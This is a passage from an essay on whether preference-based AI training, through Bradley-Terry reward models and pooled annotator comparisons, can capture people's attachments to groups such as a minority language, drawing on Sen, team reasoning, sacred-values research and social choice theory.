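Current AI agents, Wang argues, cannot recognise these cases, because they optimise. An agent that turns several objectives into one score will always find that one option wins or that they tie. As a possible remedy, Wang sketches an ensemble, a set of slightly different reward models that must be unanimous before the agent counts itself as having a preference. Suppose that the large school scores 8 for exams and 2 for language, and the small school scores 5 and 6. One model gives exams 60% of the weight and language 40%:

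large school: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6; small school: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4

Another weights them equally:

large school: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.0; small school: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5

The models disagree, so the agent reports a hard choice. The models still disagree when the large school's exam score rises to 8.5, so the choice passes the small-improvement test. Both models favour the large school only if its score is above 9. Somebody still has to decide which weightings to include, and Wang hasn't tested the idea.

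The objection seems weaker against an adviser than against a system that acts. Tan and colleagues already ask a good assistant to recognise hard choices and leave them to the person, so the assistant can follow that norm of its role even when other norms conflict about which school is better. Wang's main examples are self-driving cars and the allocation of donated organs, where the machine has to choose. Wang also thinks that a person who resolves a hard choice by deliberating partly remakes herself. If so, an assistant that quietly decided for Maite would take away her chance to do that.

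### Whether the assistant needs a theory of the self

Hospitals commonly let adult Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions. A doctor can follow that norm without deciding whether the patient's faith is part of who she is or only something she holds very dear. An assistant could treat Maite the same way. If it follows a rule against talking parents out of a language or a faith, it will behave correctly towards both her and the woman who merely likes the language very much. The dispute over preference data seemed to depend on whether any difference between the two women matters in practice, but that question would rarely arise if the assistant followed such a rule.

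This makes norm-first views attractive, and it is awkward for anyone who hoped they would vindicate the socially constituted self. Leibo and colleagues give an account of how society forms people, but a developer could reject it and still build the assistant that Tan and colleagues or Hadfield describe. Relational philosophers might answer that norms have reasons behind them. Hospitals adopted their rule partly because patients and lawyers argued about what it would mean to force a transfusion on a believer. An assistant needs some idea of what the existing rules were meant to protect when it meets a case that none of them covers, such as a parent who asks it to speak only the majority language with a child who keeps answering in the other language.

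That idea has to come from the people who negotiate the rules, which puts a small community at a disadvantage. Tan and colleagues remark that if we want AI to follow standards that "we" endorse, we had better make sure a "we" exists. Maite's language may have a few thousand speakers among the hundreds of millions of people who use the same assistant, and most of the others have never had to think about losing a language. A separate assistant would let the speakers set their own standards, but the school also depends on the decisions of majority-language families, who would be using a different assistant.

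## Whether individual answers reveal attachments to a group

Developers building an assistant for speakers of Maite's language will probably start by questioning them one at a time. Suppose Maite and her friend Ane each compare 100 pairs of replies, where each pair has the same content in the heritage language and the majority language. Both women pick the heritage-language reply 88 times. Ane picks it because she enjoys the language, while Maite thinks its speakers owe it to one another to use it. Maite made her 12 exceptions when the translation was too clumsy to follow.

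The Bradley-Terry formula turns both records into the same gap between scores, ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.0 points. The developer then attaches a benefit to the majority-language replies, say a month of free tutoring for the reader's child. He already has an estimate of what tutoring is worth to the two women. When both replies were in the same language, each woman took the one with tutoring about 92% of the time, which corresponds to 2.5 points. For both of them, the model therefore predicts:

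probability of choosing the heritage-language reply = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.0 − 2.5))) ≈ 38%

Ane behaves as predicted, but Maite still picks the heritage-language reply 88% of the time. The two women had given the same answers to all the developer's earlier questions, so he could not have known that the tutoring would win over only Ane.

His mistake was the subtraction, which assumes that tutoring matters as much when weighed against the heritage language as when both options have the same language. He could have checked this by asking about pairs that made the speakers choose between tutoring and the heritage language. Ten pairs would probably have been enough, since Ane would pick the heritage language about four times and Maite about nine. A preferentist can fairly say that the example exposes a gap in the questionnaire. But the extra questions would show only that tutoring rarely changes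 Maite's choice. Another speaker, who felt no obligation but suspected that the tutor would speak only the majority language, might give the same answers.

### Sympathy and commitment

Amartya Sen described the difference between people like Ane and Maite in "Rational Fools" (1977), an essay on what economists assume about motives. He distinguished commitment from sympathy, in which a person's concern for others affects her own welfare. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to help stop it, that is commitment. Sen tied commitment to choices that a person expects to leave her worse off than another option she has. He thought that many commitments are to groups between the self and all of humanity, such as families, local communities and social classes.

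Russell's formula, which adds a share of Bob's well-being to Alice's utility, describes sympathy well. If Maite's mother is sad that the boy can't speak to her, Maite is sad too, and she gains something by preventing that sadness. Commitment breaks the link between people's choices and their welfare. Maite refuses tutoring that she would have liked her son to have, so a developer who treats her choice as a measure of her welfare will wrongly conclude that she lost nothing by refusing. The error does no harm if the developer only wants to predict her choices.

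To help separate the two motives, an interviewer might ask Maite whether she would still choose the small school if neither she nor her mother would ever learn whether it survived. Someone who mainly wants to avoid feeling bad should then care much less. However, the question would not distinguish someone who simply wants the language to survive from someone who thinks she has a duty to it, because neither motive depends on learning the outcome.

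Sen also claimed, more boldly, that committed people may act on goals that are not their own. The philosopher Philip Pettit doubted this in a 2005 article, because anyone who acts deliberately seems to be pursuing a goal of her own. If Maite acts for the village, he could say, the village's survival has become one of her goals and belongs in her utility function. This is a good reply if what she does depends only on what she wants, but the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a theory in which it also depends on something else.

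### "What should we do?"

The theory is called team reasoning. Suppose the small school will stay open only if both Maite and one neighbour keep their children there. If both stay, each family rates the result 3. A family that moves its child to the large school rates the result 2, whatever the other family does. A family that stays alone rates it 0, because the school closes mid-year.

If Maite asks what *she* should do, the answer depends on p, the probability she assigns to her neighbour staying. Staying is worth 3p to her and leaving is worth 2, so she should stay only if p is above two thirds. If each mother thinks the other is as likely to leave as to stay, both leave and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had stayed. If each mother instead counts the other family's result as fully as her own, staying is worth 2 + 4p and leaving is worth 4 − 2p. This lowers the threshold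 to one third, but each still has to guess what the other will do.

A team reasoner asks what *we* should do. She finds the best combination of choices, which is for both families to stay, and does her part. Sugden thought this makes sense only if she has some confidence that the others reason the same way. Bacharach emphasised that people usually ask about "I" or "we" because of how they see the situation, not because they choose to. Having interests in common makes the "we" question more likely.

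Asking more about preferences does not fully solve this problem for value learning. If a developer asks each mother alone which school she would pick, both may say the large one, and he will have recorded their guesses about what the other will do. Asking them to rank the joint outcomes is better, but those rankings are the same whether the mothers reason as individuals or as a team. Even complete and accurate utility functions would therefore not tell him which school they will choose. He also needs to know whether each mother sees the decision as her own or as one they make together.

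There is some evidence that people reason this way. Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose reported two experiments in 2008, one with lifelike stories and one with abstract games, in which most players preferred the choices that team reasoning recommends to those that ordinary game theory supports. But the researchers inferred the players' reasoning from their choices, and some players may have been generous, or expected generosity, without thinking of a "we".

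### Reminding people who they are

If answers depend on which identity comes to mind, researchers should be able to change them by reminding people of a particular identity, which psychologists call priming. In *The conflicting choices of alternating selves*, LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk (2010) reminded people of their identity as a student or a family member, or as Chinese or American, and then gave them choices to make. The choices shifted towards the identity they had been reminded of, so the same person could express conflicting preferences under different identities. The reminders affected only people who held the identity and identified with it.

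In further studies, LeBoeuf and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with an earlier choice if they had a different identity in mind when they evaluated or used what they had chosen. Maite might pick the large school in March, after an assistant has asked about her son's exams, and regret it in September when she hears him answer his grandmother in the wrong language. Even an accurate record of her March choice would be a poor guide to what she can live with.

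*Social Identity and Preferences* (Benjamin, Choi and Strickland, 2007) describes another well-known experiment, in which Asian-American subjects who were reminded of their ethnicity became more willing to wait for a larger sum of money. The race and gender results are less reassuring, because they changed between the 2007 draft and the version published in 2010. In the draft, black subjects from non-immigrant families made more risk-averse choices after a reminder of their race, and a reminder of gender moved people towards whatever they thought was typical of their sex. In the published version, the same group of black subjects became more willing to wait for a larger sum, and the reminder of gender had no effect.

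The paper's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Social Identity and Preferences*, lists one attempt to repeat the work with new data, by Fiala and colleagues in 2026, and classes it as failed. The attempt was part of SCORE, a large replication programme in the social sciences. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, report that 49.3% of 164 papers in the programme replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, which typically had ample statistical power to detect effects of the original size. They add that a replication can also fail because it was poorly designed or because it differed from the original study in a way that nobody thought important.

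Other evidence on priming is mixed. A 1999 experiment found that Asian-American women did better on a maths test after a reminder of their ethnicity and worse after a reminder of their sex, and Benjamin and colleagues borrowed its method. *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* reports that, among participants who knew both stereotypes, those reminded of being Asian averaged 4.83 correct answers and those reminded of being female averaged 4.30, but women who got neither reminder did best, with 5.19. The difference between the two primed groups was not significant, and the margin of error included both no effect and a fairly large one.

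Gardner, Gabriel and Lee (1999) used a subtler reminder, having students circle the pronouns in a story, either "I" and "me" or "we" and "us". They found that the "we" version moved students towards collective values. Wu (2021) found no such movement in a preregistered replication, presented in the conference poster *Self-construal priming does not shift self-descriptions, value endorsement, or social obligation judgment*. By contrast, Springer Nature Communities' *Is China Now Bicultural?* describes a study that showed young people in mainland China pictures representing China, the United States or no culture, and found evidence that they switch between two cultural outlooks.

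Wu tested whether culture forms lasting habits of thought or only changes which thoughts come readily to mind. If habits matter more, circling pronouns for a few minutes should do little, and Maite's attachment would be steadier than the priming studies imply. That would help preferentists, since the same question would get much the same answer on different days. It would also suit communitarians, who never claimed that a pronoun could activate a deep attachment. The priming studies are therefore weak evidence that a person has several sets of preferences. They justify little more than varying the order and wording of a developer's questions.

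### Offers that backfire

The tutoring example assumed that a benefit could leave Maite unmoved. Research on sacred values suggests that it might even push her the other way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses this term for values that a community treats as too important to trade for ordinary goods such as money. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki tested how people react when such a trade is proposed, surveying 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students.

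Each participant read one of several hypothetical peace deals, assigned at random. One version required a painful concession, such as giving up land or the refugees' right to return. Another added a material benefit, such as money, to the same concession. In a third, there was no added money, but the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

Among participants who had said that no benefit could justify the concession, the added money increased anger and support for violent opposition, while the other side's symbolic sacrifice reduced both. Participants who did not see the issue as sacred showed no such backlash. A model that adds up scores cannot reproduce this pattern, because in such a model an extra benefit can only make a deal more attractive. A more flexible model could reproduce it by including a term for payments offered in exchange for something sacred, but the developer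 would have to know what the person regards as sacred and what would count as an insult.

Because the deals were assigned at random, the difference in reactions is good evidence that the money itself caused offence. However, the researchers measured what people said about hypothetical deals during a violent conflict, when saying you would never give in can also be a way of bargaining. A later study found a similar backlash among the small minority of Iranians who treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred. This provides some support, but it is not independent because some of the same researchers worked on both studies.

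Firm refusals may also soften. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people who called a value absolute often relented when they had to think of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely. So if Maite refuses every offer, a developer should record what she was offered and what she said when pressed, rather than just entering her refusal as an infinite number.

Identity also responds to incentives in some settings. In China, parents whose ethnicities differ choose which one to register for their child, and some policies give material benefits to minorities. *Individual vs. Social Motives in Identity Choice* finds that such policies make parents choose minority status more often on average, but that the response varies widely from place to place, which may reflect local norms. Although these are real decisions, unlike answers about an imaginary peace deal, a parent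 can register a child as a minority for the benefits without feeling more attached to the group, or decline because of what the neighbours would think. An official who used the register to measure attachment would be making the same mistake as the developer who reads Maite's and Ane's 88% as the same thing.

### Asking about the tie itself

All these methods infer an attachment from choices or reactions, but the psychologist William Swann and his colleagues ask about it directly. They study identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group in which a person keeps a strong sense of herself as an individual. In their simplest measure, from 2009, a person chooses one of five pictures, each showing a small circle for herself and a large one for the group. The circles are apart in the first picture and overlap more in each one after it, until the small circle is inside the large one in the last.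 People who choose the last picture count as fused.

Measures of identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group, are probably the closest psychologists have come to measuring a constitutive attachment. They rely on individuals' answers, but those answers aren't preferences, since nobody is asked to rank outcomes. In *Dying and Killing for One's Group* (2010), Swann and colleagues gave Spanish participants versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless somebody intervenes. Participants fused with Spain were more willing than others to say they would jump in front of the trolley to save fellow Spaniards. They were also more willing to say this about saving other Europeans, but not Americans, so they weren't just unusually self-sacrificing.

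People can say they would die for someone without ever having to do it, so questionnaires can make the link between fusion and willingness to sacrifice look closer than it is. On a later verbal scale of fusion, people rate statements such as "I am one with my country", but also one about doing more for the country than other members would. Someone who agrees with that will naturally agree to sacrifices in the next questionnaire. More convincing evidence comes from a survey of 179 Libyans who had taken part in the 2011 uprising, published by Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues in 2014. Most felt as fused with their battalion as with their family. When they had to pick one, front-line fighters were more likely than men in support roles to pick the battalion. The survey came after the fighting, so it can't show whether combat created these ties or whether the most attached men went to the front.

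The battalions were only months old, and many of their members had volunteered. This supports the earlier point that attachments can be chosen and still partly make a person who she is. A developer could show Maite and Ane the circles, and they might well choose different pictures. But even a perfect measure of fusion wouldn't reveal what Maite thinks she owes the other speakers. She might feel completely one with them and still think that sending her son to the large school doesn't let any of them down.

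### What a forest is worth

Environmental economists have worried about this problem for decades, because governments want to know how much people value things that nobody sells. They usually ask individuals how much they would pay to protect a wetland, for example. The philosopher Mark Sagoff thought that this confuses people's roles as consumers and as citizens. He once asked his students about a plan to build a Disney ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Nearly all said they would enjoy going there, but nearly all thought it should not be built. They gave the first answer as consumers and the second as citizens, without changing their minds. This was a classroom exercise, not an experiment, but it illustrates the difference between the two roles.

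In a study published in 2011, Jasper Kenter and colleagues tested what happens when people discuss such questions together. They offered villagers in the Solomon Islands choices between packages of forest benefits at different costs. After group exercises and discussion, some of these benefits had in effect become priceless, because participants would not give them up at any cost the researchers offered. Individual interviews alone would have produced a price for them.

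In a further study in 2016, Kenter, Jobstvogt and colleagues compared what British divers and sea anglers would pay individually to protect places in the sea with the prices that groups agreed were fair. They took measurements at several stages to separate the effects of information from those of discussion. The groups' values differed from those that individuals had given. This shows that a survey of individuals can't stand in for a group's considered view, which also applies to discussions run with AI. It doesn't show that discussion brought out values the groups had held all along, because asking what someone would pay is different from asking what would be fair, and some people go along with the most confident speaker.

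Wiktor Adamowicz and colleagues asked in 1998 whether these valuation methods could work for indigenous communities and their forests. They warned that some places may be sacred, so that no compensation is acceptable, and that adding up individual answers may misstate the value of something a community holds in common. If the community owns the forest, an official should ask what it would accept to give the forest up, not what its members would pay to keep it. The answers to these two questions can differ greatly, because people's incomes limit what they can pay but not what they may reasonably demand.

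The same choice is hidden in questions about the small school. Asking Maite how much worse an exam record she would accept to keep teaching in her language assumes she must give something up to keep it. The developer could instead ask what the authorities would have to offer for her to agree to its removal. A preferentist can use either wording, but he can't determine from her preferences which one is fair.

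### What people say about the replies they chose

PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is one of the few large AI datasets that can show the reasons for people's choices. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes its survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries. Most of them then talked to several language models, rated the replies, and explained their ratings in their own words. In some conversations they could choose any subject, but in others the instructions steered them towards their values or towards a subject on which people in their community might disagree.

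These last two kinds of conversation should be the best place to see values affecting people's preferences. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the explanations people gave in these conversations. People cited agreement with the reply's values in only 11.4% of the feedback. They cited helpfulness in 55.7%, factual accuracy in 29.5% and fluency in 17.4%, often giving several reasons at once.

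Yao and colleagues divided the pairs into quarters by how much the two replies differed in the values they expressed. The share of choices that people explained by citing values did not rise steadily with this difference. It was 5.7% in the quarter with the smallest difference, then 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%. Even when replies expressed very different values, people mostly said they had chosen for other reasons. A reward model fitted to these choices would learn a good deal about clear and accurate writing, which fits Tan and colleagues' suggestion that annotators are judging whether a reply is good of its kind.

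The 11.4% is not a reliable measure of how often values mattered in people's choices. People don't always mention their real reasons, and a comment about helpfulness can rest on a value. Maite, for example, might call a reply unhelpful because it ignored her language. The comments were also short, and a language model sorted them. Still, the figure shows that a developer who hasn't asked people for their reasons can't treat a preference in a conversation about values as a preference for those values.

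He could drop the comparison and ask people outright what they want. The PRISM survey did this by asking people to describe in two to five sentences how an AI model should behave. In these answers, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found distinctions between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which a choice between two replies cannot record. They also point out that such a choice doesn't let an annotator separate her personal preference from her view of the public good. But people meant different things by even the most common request, truthfulness (49%). Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views. The answers were also short, averaging 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as whatever was uppermost in people's minds. Maite could fill 40 words with requests for accuracy and politeness without thinking of the school.

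### Two answers from the same person

Yao and colleagues built a dataset, Re³Culture, to try to avoid these problems. They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and gathered answers to over 6,000 questions about concrete situations. Participants picked questions they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to get a different answer elsewhere. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered, wrote a reply guided by that ranking, and listed inappropriate responses.

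They had to keep two perspectives apart: the personal perspective, which covered their own priorities and judgments, and the perceived-community perspective, which covered what they believed their community expects today, even if they disagreed. The two sets of values were similar but not the same. This approach improves on datasets like Community Alignment, which asked only for personal opinions. If Maite's own view differs from what she thinks the village expects, the data includes both, and a developer can at least see the difference.

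But neither instruction covers what "we" should do. A team reasoner works out her part in something she and her neighbours do together. Her answer is therefore different from a purely personal preference, and also from a report of what her neighbours expect, since she may think they are all about to make a mistake. The rule against blending the perspectives makes the data cleaner, but it only works if people can separate them, and communitarians dispute that someone like Maite can.

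The dataset also shows that a general list of someone's values reveals little about their priorities in a concrete situation. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire about their basic values, and Yao and colleagues used it to predict which of two values the same person would rank higher in a given situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also varied by subject. On average, conformity ranked above independence of thought and action in questions about law and justice, but well below it in questions about personal life choices. A language model translated people's answers about these situations into the questionnaire's categories, which may have hidden some of the connection between the two. Even so, an assistant told only that Maite values tradition would have almost no basis for suggesting which school she should consider.

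Similar conclusions can also come from different values. In one example, a participant from Singapore and another from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean participant cared about accuracy, while the Chinese participant cared about public safety and social order. If a false report calmed people, the two might disagree.

Ranking one's values before replying helps to record such reasons. A language model rated 95.3% of the replies as fitting the values their writers had ranked. But the figure was still 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values, so this test is not very demanding. On a stricter test, 34.9% of the replies clearly followed the order of the real ranking, compared with 12.5% for the swapped one. The ranking therefore carries some information, though about two-thirds of the replies did not clearly reflect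 it. People also wrote their replies just after ranking their values, and the two might have matched less well a month later.

### Not a contrast between East and West

In 1991, the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued that North Americans tend to see themselves as independent and that people in countries such as Japan tend to see themselves as interdependent. Psychologists call such beliefs about oneself self-construals, and the contrast has shaped much research. A developer might conclude from it that individual questions suit Western users and that Asian users need something more relational.

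Vivian Vignoles and colleagues surveyed 2,924 students in 16 countries and 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries for *Beyond the "East–West" Dichotomy* (2016). A single scale from independent to interdependent did not fit the answers. The researchers needed seven scales, which measure self-reliance separately from making one's own decisions, for example, and feeling connected to others separately from putting their interests first. Maite could make all her own decisions and still put her family's interests before her own. Cultural groups were independent in some of these ways and interdependent in others, and the pattern varied with a society's wealth and religious heritage as well as with how individualist it was.

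In Re³Culture's survey of basic values, groups defined by age, sex, region or ethnicity within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as whole cultures did, at 0.354. Developers who used a person's country to decide which questions to ask would therefore often guess wrong. They would do better to ask everyone about their ties to groups and let people who have none say so.

### Better questions, or no single answer

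A preferentist can treat almost all of this as advice on writing questionnaires. A questionnaire can ask people to weigh the benefit against the language, ask about joint outcomes, record refusals, vary the wording, and ask what people think is fair as well as what they want. Individuals can answer these questions, as the Solomon Islanders, the settlers and the people who chose between circles did. So the evidence does not support the claim that individual answers fail to reveal attachments. It raises doubts about one kind of individual answer, the quick choice between two replies whose difference may have nothing to do with any group.

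The alternative reading is that Maite has no single answer that a better question could uncover, because what she prefers depends on whether she is thinking as a mother, as a speaker of the language or as one of "us". The priming experiments would be the most direct evidence for this, but they are too unreliable to count for much. Team reasoning makes a stronger case, since it shows why a person's choice can depend on how she frames a decision even when her ranking of the outcomes stays the same. In the valuation studies, people also changed their answers after talking to others, and the data give no reason to think the later answer is more truly theirs than the earlier one.

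Sen suggested a way to combine these readings. He thought a single ranking of outcomes was not enough to describe a person, and proposed that people also rank their rankings. Maite might have one ranking that reflects her family's interests and another that reflects what she owes the village, and she may have a view about which should guide her choice of school. A developer could show her both sets of answers, with the questions that produced them, and ask which she stands by.

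Even then, somebody has to decide which rankings she compares. Edelman and colleagues point out that political pressure has made test scores the focus of debates about education, so people may never voice a shared wish for creative or well-rounded citizens. An interviewer with the same focus could ask Maite to compare two rankings of exam results and think he had been thorough.

The better questions have worked if she can choose between her rankings and makes the same choice when someone asks her in the other language or with her mother in the room. But she may say that she would pick the large school as a mother and the small one as a speaker, and that neither role is more truly her. In that case, asking her again won't help, and a developer who keeps only her latest answer is choosing for her.

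## What adding up preferences does to attachments that a group shares

Even if a developer asks good questions and learns how much the language matters to everyone who speaks it, the rule he uses to combine their answers into one system can lose an attachment that every answer recorded correctly. Sometimes a better question would recover it. In other cases, asking again would change nothing because nobody's answers contain the attachment any longer, or because other people's answers outweigh it.

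### A hundred households and one language

A hundred households share a minority language. A household that switches to the majority language at home gains 3, say because the children do better at school. The language's survival is worth 10 to each household, on a scale we assume is the same for all. Every switch lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point, so each household loses 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 in expectation.

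A household that switches gains 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 whatever the others do, so trusting its neighbours would not change its choice. But if k households switch, each of them ends up 3 − 0.1k better off than if none had. That gain falls to zero when 30 switch, and when all 100 switch, every household is 7 worse off.

An assistant now shows each of the 100 households two replies, one recommending switching and one recommending keeping the language. With a gap of 2.9 points, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that about 95 households will prefer the advice to switch. The developer trains the assistant on these answers, and it then advises every household to switch, even though each answer was only about what one household should do. If the developer had asked which advice the assistant should give to every household, the gap would have been 7 points in the other direction, and practically all of them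 would have chosen the advice to keep the language.

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also considers everyone else it affects. Advice to switch is directly aligned with each household that asks for it, but each switch lowers the combined utility of the other 99 households by 9.9. Adding up preferences did not cause this collective action problem. A planner who summed the households' utilities over whole outcomes would find a net loss of 7 for every switch. The developer's mistake was to ask about a private choice, and he can correct it by asking the same individuals about a common rule. Each household would still gain 2.9 by breaking the rule, but the assistant would at least stop encouraging it to do so.

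### When the children no longer mind

Now suppose the parents did switch. Their children never learned the language, and when they set up a hundred households of their own they value its survival at 0. Only the gain of 3 affects their answers, so they prefer the majority language by 3 points whether the developer asks about their own household or about a rule for everyone. The second question would have revealed the parents' attachment, but the children have none to reveal. A developer who retrained his system on fresh answers every year would see support for the minority language fall, and could truthfully report that people were getting more of what they wanted, even if the assistant's own advice had started the decline.

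This is the loss communitarians have in mind. If the language is an irreducibly social good, as Taylor thought, something of value has disappeared even though the loss appears in no living person's ranking of outcomes.

Individualists answer that nobody is then worse off. Almost everyone alive descends from people who spoke a language that has since died out, and few feel deprived of it. This is hard to fault as a claim about the children, but it is less convincing about the parents, who each lose 7 while they live and may be unable to talk to their own grandchildren. After the parents die, whether they are worse off depends on whether their wishes still count. A preferentist who included Maite's wish about the year 2150 in her utility function would need to explain why it should stop counting when she dies. Even if the parents' wishes still count, they may be outweighed. Their combined loss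 is 700 and each later generation gains 300, so by the third generation of descendants the sum favours the switch.

An individualist who regrets the loss might compare two possible histories. In one, the language survives, and the children have it and value it at 10. In the other, they gain 3 and miss nothing. Judged by the people who live in each, the history with the language is better by 7. But the same reasoning would recommend teaching children to love whatever is easiest to supply. The philosopher Christoph Fehige argued in 1998 that creating a desire and then satisfying it does no good, and if he is right, the 10 adds no value. So a communitarian who thinks the loss is real needs an argument about what the language was worth or how the children came not to care, and data on the children's preferences can't provide either argument.

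### Ten members and ninety outsiders

The hundred households all wanted the same thing, but in most towns they would live among people who want something else. Suppose a town of ten speakers and ninety outsiders has to decide whether to keep its small school open (option M) or merge it into the large one (option N), and the council consults an assistant trained on residents' preferences. Each speaker gets 1.0 from M and 0 from N. Each outsider gets 0.6 from M, which costs taxpayers more, and 0.8 from N.

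The total for M is 10 × 1.0 + 90 × 0.6 = 64, and the total for N is 10 × 0 + 90 × 0.8 = 72, so the merger has the higher total. It would also win a majority vote by 90 to 10. Choosing the option whose worst-off group has the higher average would instead keep the school, because the lowest group average is 0.6 under M and 0 under N.

The vote and the equally weighted sum both satisfy a condition that social choice theorists call anonymity, which means that the result stays the same if any two people exchange their preferences. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, when there are two options, majority rule is the only method that satisfies anonymity, treats the options alike and always responds to a change of vote. Anonymity rules out the unequal weights that Harsanyi's theorem permits, so a landlord cannot have ten votes. But it also means that the result would be the same if the ten people who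 want the school had nothing in common and each wanted it for a private reason. Neither method takes into account that they share a language and that the school helps to keep it alive.

Pooled training discards more information than anonymity requires. An anonymous rule gives the same result if two people swap their complete sets of answers, so it can still use the fact that one person gave a certain forty answers. The usual pool of comparisons doesn't record which answers came from the same person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent calls to collect feedback by individual or by group instead of pooling it anonymously, but points out that this leaves open how to combine the answers afterwards.

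### Counting what people want for others

Ronald Dworkin objected in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that adding up preferences can count some people twice. He separated personal preferences, about what someone will have or do herself, from external preferences, about what others should have or do. In his example, a town can build a swimming pool or a theatre, and some residents who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. Each swimmer then benefits from her own preference and an admirer's.

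Outsiders' preferences about the speakers could also decide whether the school stays open. Suppose 45 outsiders like the idea of the speakers keeping their language, and this raises what each of them gets from M by 0.2. M's total rises by 9 to 73, which beats N's 72, so the outsiders' approval keeps the school open. If the same 45 people wanted the speakers to assimilate, their preference would count against the school. H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin in 1979 that this isn't double counting, since each outsider's preference enters the sum once, and leaving it out would undercount that person. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin's point still raises the worry that what a minority gets will depend on what its neighbours think of it.

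His remedy was to leave external preferences out, which could be disastrous for the hundred households. Of the 10 points that each household attaches to the language, some are personal, because its members want people to talk to, and the rest are external, because they want their neighbours' grandchildren to speak it after they die. If 6 of the points are personal, a rule that everyone should switch would leave each household 6 − 3 = 3 points worse off, and the developer correctly advises against it. If only 2 are personal, the same rule appears to benefit each household by 1 point. The developer would then advise everyone to switch, and by their full preferences each household would lose 7 points. The advice depends on how the developer divides the 10 points, and people who care about a shared language may not know where the division lies.

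### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers who pool annotators' comparisons are using a voting rule, even if they don't intend to. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that when annotators differ in ways hidden from a Bradley-Terry model, the fitted model ranks replies by their Borda count, which is how often people prefer each reply to another drawn at random.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, give a short proof. When the fit is as good as possible, the following holds for every reply y:

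how often y actually wins, on average = average over the other replies z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z)))

If the two sides differed, the developer could improve the fit by adjusting y's score. The right-hand side rises with r_y, so a reply that wins more often must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Borda uses only an option's position in each person's ranking, so it ignores how strongly she feels. Suppose each speaker got 2 from keeping the school instead of 1. The sum would now favour M by 74 to 72, but if everyone reliably picks what she prefers, the comparisons would still favour the merger by 90 to 10. *Distributional Preference Learning* illustrates this problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income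 students pay for college, so it learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs. But ignoring intensity also usefully limits the power of people with extreme preferences, such as Bob, who wanted only one exact outcome.

The result can also depend on how many versions of each option the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds nine clumsier versions of M, which everybody ranks just below M. M now beats N for 10% of people and each of the new versions for everyone, an average of 91%. N beats M and each of the new versions for 90% of people, so M wins although nobody's preferences have changed. In practice this would more often hurt the speakers than help them, since language models produce far more variations on majority-language replies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours. Using it requires a definition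 of closeness, and two replies that look the same to an outsider may differ in a form of address that a speaker would find insulting.

Some developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins. The nine copies would then not help M, but this step would also discard the ten speakers' answers before training.

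These results apply to a model that can give every reply its own score. Real reward models score all replies with the same parameters, and the survey explains a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that the best fit can then reverse a preference on which every annotator agrees. This can happen when other comparisons influence the parameters more, because they are more numerous or involve larger differences between the replies. Questions about a small language are rare, so even unanimous answers to them might be overridden in this way.

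### What averages conceal

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much people can lose when a system learns from their comparisons instead of their utilities. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the trained system achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of what they could have had. The paper puts utilities between 0 and 1 and gives each annotator her own Bradley-Terry formula, which multiplies the gap between her utilities for the two options by a number, β.

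A higher β means that people choose the option they prefer more reliably. This makes distortion worse, because how often people choose against a preference is evidence of how weak it is. Suppose each outsider values the merger at only 0.65 and keeping the school at 0.60, while the speakers' values stay the same. Keeping the school now has the higher total, 64 to 58.5. With β = 2, outsiders choose against their preference often enough that only 48.4% of all answers favour the merger, so the majority favours the better option. With β = 5, the merger gets 50.7% of answers and wins despite its lower total.

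Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), or about 2.5 when β is 5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. Instead of using a reward model, it searches for a system whose replies no rival system could beat in more than half of comparisons. Standard RLHF has at least roughly twice as much distortion when β is high, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β when training must also keep the model close to its original version.

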